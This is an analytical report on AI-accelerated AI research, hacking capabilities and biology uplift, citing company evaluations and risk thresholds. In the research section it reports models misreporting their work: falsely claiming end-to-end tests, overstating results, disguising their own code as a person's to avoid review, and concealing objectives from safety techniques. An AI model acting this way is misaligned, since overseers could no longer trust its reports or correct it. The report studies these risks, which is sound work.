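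Based on standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power used in training, researchers would have expected a slowdown. These laws usually describe loss as a fixed floor plus an amount that shrinks by the same percentage each time computing power doubles. If that amount shrinks by 10% a year, it falls from 1.00 to 0.90 in the first year, but only from 0.90 to 0.81 in the second. A sevenfold acceleration is therefore striking, but AI research automation is only one possible cause. OpenAI may also have used much more computing power or better data, or its human researchers may have had better ideas. A model that has become much better at predicting OpenAI's code may also have improved less at other tasks.

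### What AI researchers still do badly

Models are much weaker at original research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether they could invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed. The models hadn't seen the human method and ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

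In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. Two questions and one training method are a small sample, but they suggest that an agent can carry out every step of a project and still produce nothing an expert would accept.

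An Anthropic project shows how a clear score can help AI agents do open-ended research. The agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Their score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

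Anthropic also tested research judgment more directly, using 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. Because Anthropic had selected moments when people did badly, it repeated the test on 127 moments when they had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

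How much this weakness slows AI development depends on how often progress needs a new idea. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at much of that. By Amdahl's law, research could become 10 times as fast if people kept only the 10% of the work that needs the most judgment and AI did the rest instantly. That is an upper limit, because experiments would still need time and chips. Agents with poor judgment would also waste some of those chips on experiments not worth running.

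The results from Epoch AI and from Kirgis and colleagues are good evidence that AI can't yet replace a company's best researchers, but weaker evidence that it can't greatly speed up their work. METR similarly criticized Anthropic's February risk report for missing the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before automating all of it.

### How faster research could lead to catastrophe

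Faster research leaves less time to make each model safe. Suppose a company releases a new model every six months and needs four months to study each one properly. If AI cuts the interval to three months and the study still takes four, the company is always relying on a model it doesn't yet understand. Anthropic told investors that its models may improve faster than it can develop, test and introduce the matching safety measures, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). Anthropic has also asked AI developers, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their successors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*.

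AI can also speed up safety research, as the supervision experiment suggests. If it sped up safety and capabilities research equally, safety work would not fall further behind. However, agents do best when a program can score their results. A developer can easily measure whether training code runs faster, but has no reliable way to score whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tested. The parts of safety research that are hardest to measure are therefore likely to speed up least.

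A model that helps build its successor could also pass on its own flaws. Anthropic trained Mythos 5 partly on data generated by other models, and its staff used Mythos 5 to translate prompts for safety tests. The company also documented cases in which Mythos 5 falsely reported testing work from end to end, or reported a software release as healthy without checking enough. If a model with that habit graded the next model's practice work, it might give high marks to confident reports of tests that never took place, and the next model would learn to write more of them.

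Anthropic describes a more extreme version, in which misalignment starts out rare but becomes more common and less well understood with each generation of models, until people lose control. There is no public evidence that this has begun. Models could also pass on good behaviour, and a developer can test each new model and correct the faults it finds. The greatest danger comes from faults that the tests miss, particularly if the older model helped to write the tests. Nolan reported that Anthropic had warned investors that misaligned models could undermine its safety research or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models.

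People may also gradually stop understanding how their own systems work. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic calculated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which makes it a useful addition to human review but a poor replacement for it. In one case, Mythos 5 tried to pass off its own code as a person's to avoid a second review.

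Anthropic says in its filing that it could lose visibility into its own operations. It also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure how aligned they are. If that happened while AI was doing more of the research, the company would be delegating more work to systems it understood less well.

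### What the thresholds require

Anthropic's threshold for automated research applies to AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. The threshold covers fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, including weapons, energy, robotics and AI itself. In AI research, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that is attributable to AI.

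In June, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was below this threshold. The model didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic also combines a model's test results into a single capability score and compares it with the past trend. Mythos 5 was about as far above the trend as Mythos Preview had been, but compounding acceleration should have pushed it further above. METR's outside testing was consistent with the decision.

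Less than five months later, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The warning rests on internal estimates and expectations for future models, and Anthropic said that no existing model had met the definition. IT之家 notes that sceptics see a share-sale filing as partly promotion, and think a claim to be close to self-improving AI may attract investors. But companies also list risks in filings to protect themselves in case those risks materialise, so the warning may be both sincere and strongly worded.

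Anthropic also admitted in the filing that it had failed in the past to notice large increases in its research speed in time, and might fail to again. This admission is hard to explain as promotion. A score that compares finished models with a trend can reveal an acceleration only after the acceleration has produced a stronger model, so a safeguard that depends on the score could come too late for the model that crosses the threshold.

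Crossing Anthropic's threshold doesn't automatically stop development. The company must publish a risk analysis for any model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, and it can conclude that its protections keep the risk low even if the model has passed a threshold. Anthropic told investors that it doesn't intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. It is considering changing its policy to keep people in control of the process.

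OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has stricter requirements at its highest level, Critical, but a higher threshold for reaching it. At High, OpenAI must have strong security controls, which make the model harder to steal. At Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company whose research became three times as fast because of AI would pass Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of the fivefold speed-up that is one of OpenAI's tests for Critical.

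In September, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's definition of High refers to a mid-career engineer, which is a more demanding standard than an intern, so meeting the first goal doesn't put OpenAI past that threshold. But if the 2028 system can replace a researcher, OpenAI would be close to the conditions under which it must stop according to its own framework.

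### The hidden restriction in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has restricted this capability for its customers once, and the attempt went badly. When it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the model openly passed flagged questions about biology and hacking to an older model. But users who asked for help developing frontier language models would get a deliberately weaker answer without being told. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), a post by the software developer Simon Willison, quotes the system card's original wording, in which Anthropic said it would limit the model's effectiveness through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". This means it could alter the request, adjust the model's internal activity or use a slightly retrained version.

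Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document, and researchers found it within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling" and Anthropic "anti-science". He also argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying the user is itself "categorically misaligned", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies had hyped safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, objected that the policy would hold back people developing AI for cancer and Alzheimer's research.

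Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for the secrecy. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let Anthropic launch quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests that are flagged). The company warned that users might see more false positives after the change. Some customers with harmless requests might therefore get the older model more often, but they would at least know when this happened.

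The revised system card, dated 11 June, gives the safety reason for the restriction. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that it most needed to stop the developers most willing to break that rule. The classifiers were meant to cover only a few subjects, such as the systems for training large models and the design of AI chips, and not to affect most AI research.

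Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, made the main case against this reasoning. He wrote that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. He accurately described who could use the model for this research. The system card refers to the original measure in one heading as "competitive use safeguards". That label doesn't prove a commercial motive, but the restriction would have made commercial sense without any concern for safety.

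Anthropic can justify treating itself differently only if its safeguards are better than those of the developers it restricted. Outsiders had limited reason to believe they were. A month before the launch, METR had concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. Anthropic had cited the same report to explain its concern about other developers. And if the worry is the overall pace of AI development, Anthropic's own research adds to that pace and pressures its rivals to keep up.

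The charge that Anthropic was hobbling its rivals also has a weakness, because OpenAI and Google have strong models of their own and can do their research without Claude. The restriction probably mattered more to smaller developers and academics, who can't build a comparable tool, and few of them threaten Anthropic's revenue. Some of them might be careless with a powerful model, as Anthropic feared, but others study AI in the public interest. Willison welcomed the new openness but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction. Anthropic kept the restriction, and its own researchers continued to use the model without it.

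## Finding and exploiting software flaws

Suppose a program for viewing photographs crashes when a customer opens a certain file. The programmer fixing it reads the code, guesses that the program sets aside too little memory for very wide images, and makes a file with a very wide image to see if it causes the same crash. If it does, she has found the fault and can correct it. An attacker could find the fault in the same way, then adjust the file until the program ran his instructions instead of crashing.

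A vulnerability is a fault that lets someone make software do what it shouldn't, and an exploit is the file or program that takes advantage of it. The most serious exploits let attackers run any instructions they like on the victim's machine. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who wrote the software or have to fix it, so no patch, or corrected version, exists (Fortune, 2026). Browsers and operating systems have several layers of protection, so an attacker often has to combine several exploits into a chain to get through them.

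### Why hacking skill grows with coding skill

Programming and hacking share many steps, so training a model to program better also tends to make it better at hacking. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff gave Claude Opus 4.6 ordinary debugging tools and asked it to look for security flaws in widely used open-source code. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that it found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws without specific instructions or specialised knowledge. Anthropic avoided training a later model, Opus 5, directly on offensive hacking tasks, and according to SecurityWeek, the company regards that model's hacking gains as a by-product of its general improvement. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had shown significant advances in "agentic coding and cybersecurity"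 in the same few days of testing.

Anthropic's recent scores follow the same pattern. On FrontierCode, a coding test, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 32.4% for Fable 5.1, 45.5% for Opus 5.5 and 49.1% for Fable 5.2. On CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack in stages, the same three models scored 61.7%, 67.6% and 76.3% without their usual restrictions. Three models from one company are a small sample, and Anthropic may have trained some of them on security work. But together with the Opus 4.6 result, these scores suggest that the best coding agent on the market is unlikely to be poor at finding security flaws.

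### What customers buy

Anthropic sells this skill most directly through its code scanner, Claude Security, which rates each flaw it finds and suggests a fix for a person to approve. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) says that customers pay for the tokens each scan uses, with no separate fee. Vetted security teams can also use the Mythos models directly. In June, Anthropic charged the same price per token for Mythos 5 as for Fable 5, so these teams paid no premium for the hacking skill. The skill therefore adds revenue only if it leads these teams to use the model more, or to choose it over a rival's.

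The best evidence of what defenders gain comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale and started the project by giving the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, and that several were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

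These figures show that the model was useful, but not how much customers would pay for it, because Anthropic had offered the partners up to $100 million in free use. Claude Security provides somewhat better evidence of commercial demand. In its first three weeks, customers on Anthropic's enterprise plan used it with Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

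### How well the models turn flaws into exploits

Two of Anthropic's tests separate finding a flaw from exploiting it. In one, based on Google's OSS-Fuzz project, the model has to find an unknown flaw in up-to-date open-source software and take it as far as it can. A crash earns 0.2 points, and taking control of what the program does next earns 1.0. The other test starts with crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found in an old version of Firefox, and the model has to turn them into an exploit that can read a secret file. Anthropic reported these results in September 2026:

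| Model | OSS-Fuzz: trials in which it found any flaw | OSS-Fuzz: full control of the program | Firefox: working exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 131 of 250 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 221 of 250 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 245 of 250 |

The three models find flaws about equally well but differ greatly in how well they exploit them. Mythos 5.1's 98% success rate on the Firefox test doesn't mean it could take over an ordinary user's machine that often, because the test leaves out the browser's sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. On OSS-Fuzz, it gained full control in only 17 cases from about 830 starting points.

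ExploitBench, which university researchers designed, leaves more of the protections on. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores a model on 16 steps from triggering the flaw to running code of the attacker's choice. Mythos 5.1 completed the last step in 222 of 410 runs. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen information about these flaws during training, so it built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%, according to noze.it's *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?*. Astra's drop from 100% suggests that the original score was inflated, although the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. Astra still scored more than three times as high as Sol, and it found and used two zero-days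 during the test.

OpenAI also had experts assess Astra against a browser and an operating system with strong protections. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it built an exploit chain that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to complete control. Largely because of these results, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, its first model at that level, and delayed parts of the release while it strengthened its safeguards.

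The security company Irregular got slightly less alarming results when it gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and devices, with no planted flaws and no set route to success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol, and found zero-days in a widely used database system and in mobile devices. It solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular concluded that its abilities didn't extend to fully hardened targets. That conclusion seems to conflict with OpenAI's own finding, but the targets were different, and the experts working with OpenAI may have directed the model better than an automated test could. Astra also did no better than Sol on tasks that involved avoiding detection, succeeding on about half.

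Breaking into an organisation takes more than one exploit, because the attacker has to move from machine to machine. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. The Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. No defenders were watching the network, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the Institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later became the second model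 to finish.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, and Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two risk tiers for hacking. Anthropic said the model was getting closer to the upper tier but had not yet shown novel offensive capability. The models differ, but the companies also define their risk levels differently, so a customer or regulator can't compare the models by these labels alone.

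### Epoch AI's review

Some critics suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview to promote it. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* examined the public evidence and came to one conclusion about the model's ability to find software flaws and a different one about its ability to exploit them.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of exploiting software flaws into a single score. On that score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. People had thought the two models were equal partly because some tests used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older tests.

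The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one large organisations reported 142% more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security startup AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, was a particularly hard test because its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability there and raised four false alarms.

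The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he wrote that the belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities was "just not true", and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold some details, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. But Anthropic's own later results partly support Schneier, because Opus 5 found flaws as often as the Mythos models did on OSS-Fuzz. Mozilla's tenfold increase is evidence against his claim, unless Mozilla also searched much harder the second time.

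Epoch AI thought that the main practical gain in finding flaws was probably accuracy. A model that can write an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real, so people waste less time on false reports. This seems plausible. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the flaws that Anthropic's models reported in open-source software and confirmed that 94.2% were real, although maintainers might never need to fix some of those.

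### The case for giving everyone the skill

Defenders have some advantages over attackers. They have their own source code, they can scan it before releasing a product, and a single fix protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic notes that the security community and the US government have long held that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. On this view, a company that widely sells the ability to find flaws makes software safer, so its revenue doesn't conflict with safety.

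The curl result supports this argument, though critics used it to play down Mythos Preview. If a strong new model finds almost nothing in code that people and older models have checked thoroughly, it may be possible to remove most of the flaws that attackers could find. Mozilla likewise rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, but said it found no entirely new classes of vulnerability.

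Restricting the skill may also delay its spread only briefly. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* reports Anthropic's prediction that many other companies would have models as strong as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Anthropic used this as a reason to give selected defenders a head start, but it is also a reason to give the skill to everyone who writes software, since most of them will never be Glasswing partners.

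### Slow patching and the single gap

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and fixing is slow. Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws that its models have found and it has reported to open-source projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| Date | Flaws reported | Known to be patched | Not known to be patched |
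|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 (6%) | 1,499 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 (12%) | 4,458 |

Over those months, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. Although the share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, the backlog of unpatched ones tripled. The backlog would have grown faster if Anthropic could have checked its findings faster, because its models had flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws by November. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked the company to slow down.

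The backlog is probably less dangerous than it looks. It includes minor flaws and some unchecked reports that may be wrong, and Anthropic doesn't always learn when a flaw has been fixed. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found cases in which a patch had apparently come out before Anthropic reported the flaw. But these cases show that other people are finding the same flaws, and some of them may be criminals.

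A finished patch still has to reach the people who use the software. Attackers can sometimes work out a flaw from the patch that fixes it, and AI makes this much faster. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos wrote an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows in 31 minutes. A browser that updates itself may be safe within days, but a hospital that has to test every update before installing it could be exposed for weeks. In Security Point Break's *Anthropic puts Mythos on a leash* (2026), security executive Jeff Williams says that AI is making the discovery of flaws industrial while "most organizations still remediate at human speed".

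The attacker also gets to choose where to attack. Suppose a hospital runs 100 programs that people can reach over the internet, and each has a 1% chance this month of containing a flaw that an attacker can use. The chance that at least one program has such a flaw is 63%. If the hospital cuts every program's risk by 90%, the chance falls to about 10%, but if it completely secures half the programs and neglects the rest, the chance falls only to 39%. Defenders therefore need to patch widely as well as quickly. A single flaw doesn't always lead to disaster, because the hospital can keep its most important systems separate and watch for intruders. The AI Security Institute's simulated network had no such monitoring, and Irregular's results suggest that models have not been getting better at avoiding detection.

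There is little evidence yet about actual attacks. According to ThreatCluster's *Project Glasswing expands amid rising vulnerability threats*, Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that exploiting vulnerabilities had become the most common way for attackers to get in, but this doesn't show how much AI contributed. Epoch AI notes that some sceptics point out that the launch of GPT-5.5 did not cause a catastrophe. That is mildly reassuring, but GPT-5.5 was weaker at exploitation than the version of Mythos Preview that partners received, and OpenAI had safeguards against misuse. Neither example shows what would happen if a company sold the full capability to everyone.

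The 2026 evidence suggests that defenders who control their own code and can patch it quickly benefit most from these models. Claude Security's customers fixed over three times as many vulnerabilities in three weeks as open-source maintainers are known to have fixed from Anthropic's reports by November. Organisations that depend on volunteers or rarely update their software, including many that run essential services, could be worse off, at least for some years. Three security organisations concluded in a joint report cited by CyberScoop that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. Software may become much safer in the long run, as Anthropic expects, but AI companies have to decide what to sell before then.

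### Where companies draw the line

If finding flaws mainly helps defenders and exploiting them mainly helps attackers, a company could sell the first skill and restrict the second. Anthropic has moved towards this approach. Fable 5 blocked much vulnerability finding when it launched in June. Anthropic then let any customer use Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code in July, and allowed the same with Fable 5.1 in September. Both models still block exploit development and penetration testing, in which a company pays people to attack its own systems. Opus 4.8 usually handles the requests that Fable 5.1's safeguards flag. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI similarly allows secure code review with Astra but blocks exploit creation for ordinary users.

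The line between finding flaws and exploiting them has some technical basis. On the OSS-Fuzz test, Opus 5 does well at crashing programs but not nearly as well at taking control of them. But both skills seem to improve as models improve generally. Opus 5.5 scored higher on simulated attacks than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released only to vetted customers. A company that relies on its ordinary models being poor at exploitation may have to restrict them too after another generation or two.

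Anthropic also distinguishes between source code, which programmers write, and compiled binaries, the machine-readable programs that customers receive. Its models may search source code for flaws, but not binaries. Companies usually keep their source code private, so someone who has only the binary is more likely to be an outsider trying to break in. But the rule doesn't stop criminals from searching open-source code, and it blocks some legitimate uses. A hospital that wants to check the software in a new infusion pump probably has only the binary, and so does a manufacturer whose supplier has gone out of business.

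Much of the other blocked work is also legitimate. Anthropic's list of high-risk uses includes penetration testing, bug bounties (rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws), and security assessments of industrial control systems, telephone networks and payment systems. The company acknowledges that these are part of security professionals' daily work. Whether the work is criminal depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and neither is visible in the code.

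Exploits are also useful to people who only want to fix flaws. A security team with 500 reported flaws and time to repair 50 needs to know which ones an attacker could use, and a working exploit is the best proof. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks reported that Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into a serious exploit, which helped them decide which bugs to fix first. Fable 5.1 may write an input that demonstrates a flaw, so the team can confirm that the program crashes, but not that an attacker could use the crash to take over the machine. Anthropic recovers some of this value through Claude Security, where a Mythos model runs the scan and the customer receives only the findings and suggested fixes.

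Finding flaws is also the part of the skill in which the newest models have improved least. If Epoch AI is right, a customer who can use a new model to find flaws but not to exploit them misses most of its improvement over older models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would stop some legitimate work by businesses and government agencies to close security gaps. Security teams can apply to Anthropic for access with fewer restrictions, but a freelance bug hunter may find it harder than an established firm with contracts and references to prove in advance that the work is honest.

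## Expertise in biology and drug design

In the United States, a new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to go from the discovery of a biological target to approval, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Drug companies have good reason to pay for anything that shortens this, but some of what they buy from AI companies is help with ordinary office work. Neowin's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences aiming to push AI into biotech* reports that Claude's early users included Sanofi, AbbVie and Novo Nordisk, and that customers were spending far less time on clinical documents. Sanofi's chief digital officer said most of its staff used Claude daily, according to AI News' *Anthropic launches Claude for Life Sciences with new AI tools*. This revenue conflicts little with safety, because a model can summarise a clinical trial without being able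 to design a virus, but the conflict begins when customers want a model to do the science itself.

### What laboratories gain

Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, and scientists call a molecule that does this a binder. A design team proposes candidates on a computer, has a laboratory make them, and tests which ones attach. The share that attach, called the hit rate, is typically 10% to 15%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 reached nearly 50% across 12 target proteins, with two outside organisations testing its designs. A team that wants ten working binders has to make and test about 80 designs at a hit rate of 12.5%, but only 20 at 50%.

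Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* gives lower hit rates for earlier models, 26.7% for Mythos Preview and 22.6% for Opus 4.8, when they designed against all their targets in one session. The two tests used different sets of targets, so better models may not explain the whole increase. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Anthropic gave the models up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips for a 48-hour session, which would cost up to $37,500 at $3 an hour. The models used those chips to run open-source design programs, so a cloud provider might earn more from such a project than the model's developer.

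Anthropic's protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5. In one study, the model chose where to attach to each target, ran the design programs and recovered from failures without human help. The study produced strong candidates for 9 of 14 targets. But design is only a small part of developing a drug. If the faster parts used to take one year out of twelve, the whole process still takes more than eleven. OpenAI argues that early gains are worth more than the time they save because better candidates improve every later stage. That may prove true, but Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (April 2026) reported that no drug designed or discovered entirely by AI had made it through phase 3, usually the last stage of trials before approval.

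OpenAI sells a competing model for biology and drug research, GPT-Rosalind, only to organisations it has vetted. Amgen and Moderna were among the first customers. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* names Anthropic and Google as competitors. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs with pharmaceutical companies.

GPT‑Rosalind, OpenAI's specialist biology model, is only a little better at biology than the company's general-purpose models. In OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026), the updated version scores 27.5% on a medicinal chemistry test, compared with 25.1% for GPT-5.5. On a test of practical laboratory help, it scores 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scores 55.8%. A company therefore can't keep biological skill out of its ordinary product just by selling a specialist model separately.

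### The viral-shell test

Gene therapies often use a harmless virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. Companies modify the virus's outer shell to make it a better carrier, but some modifications stop the shell from assembling. For its Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic used 1,000 unpublished modified shells from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, and asked its models how likely each one was to assemble correctly. It scored the models on how well they ranked the shells that assemble correctly above those that don't.

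Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained Mythos 5 for this task, but the model did better using reasoning alone than a specialised AI model trained on protein sequences. Several older Claude models did too. When Anthropic supplied training data from a different type of the virus, the other Claude models did worse than without it, while Mythos 5's scores stayed about the same. Anthropic interpreted this as a sign of better scientific judgment.

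A gene-therapy company would pay for this skill because it could avoid making and testing many faulty shells. But Anthropic warned that the same capability, in the wrong hands, "could enable the design of dangerous viruses". The test covers only whether a shell assembles, which is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting and doesn't determine whether a virus can make anyone ill. Anthropic calls the skill a necessary but insufficient part of designing new viruses.

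Another test from Dyno shows the overlap more directly, because companies have used it both to market models and to assess their risks. People or models receive measurements of some RNA sequences, predict the results for others, and then design new sequences that should score higher. OpenAI's launch post for Rosalind advertised that the best of ten attempts beat 95% of 57 human experts at prediction. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 the same kind of test, with a comparison group of 57 people, to help assess whether the model could help create new biological weapons. The model beat the 90th-percentile human score at prediction, which Anthropic treated as a warning sign.

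Medical knowledge overlapped with knowledge that can be used to cause harm long before AI. In its August post on biology safeguards, Anthropic notes that scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people from. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash.

### What a trial with novices found

The largest public laboratory experiment on biological uplift found little benefit for beginners. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly gave half access to the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other half had only the internet. Both groups spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, working without guidance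 on five tasks that together resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who used the internet without AI (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any individual task was statistically significant among all participants, although 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show careful hand technique.

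These results don't rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, and the trial makes a very large benefit for novices using those models unlikely.

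### What Anthropic found with experts

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 involved a much stronger model and participants with more training. The participants only wrote plans, and Anthropic didn't check in a laboratory whether the designs would work.

| Test | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a crop from an imagined engineered disease | Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an AI expert | Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams with one |
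| Planning a catastrophic biological scenario | Five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user | Teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps |
| Planning a new chemical agent | Seven chemists with the model and three with only the internet | The group with the model did significantly better, but its plans still had practical obstacles the model couldn't solve |

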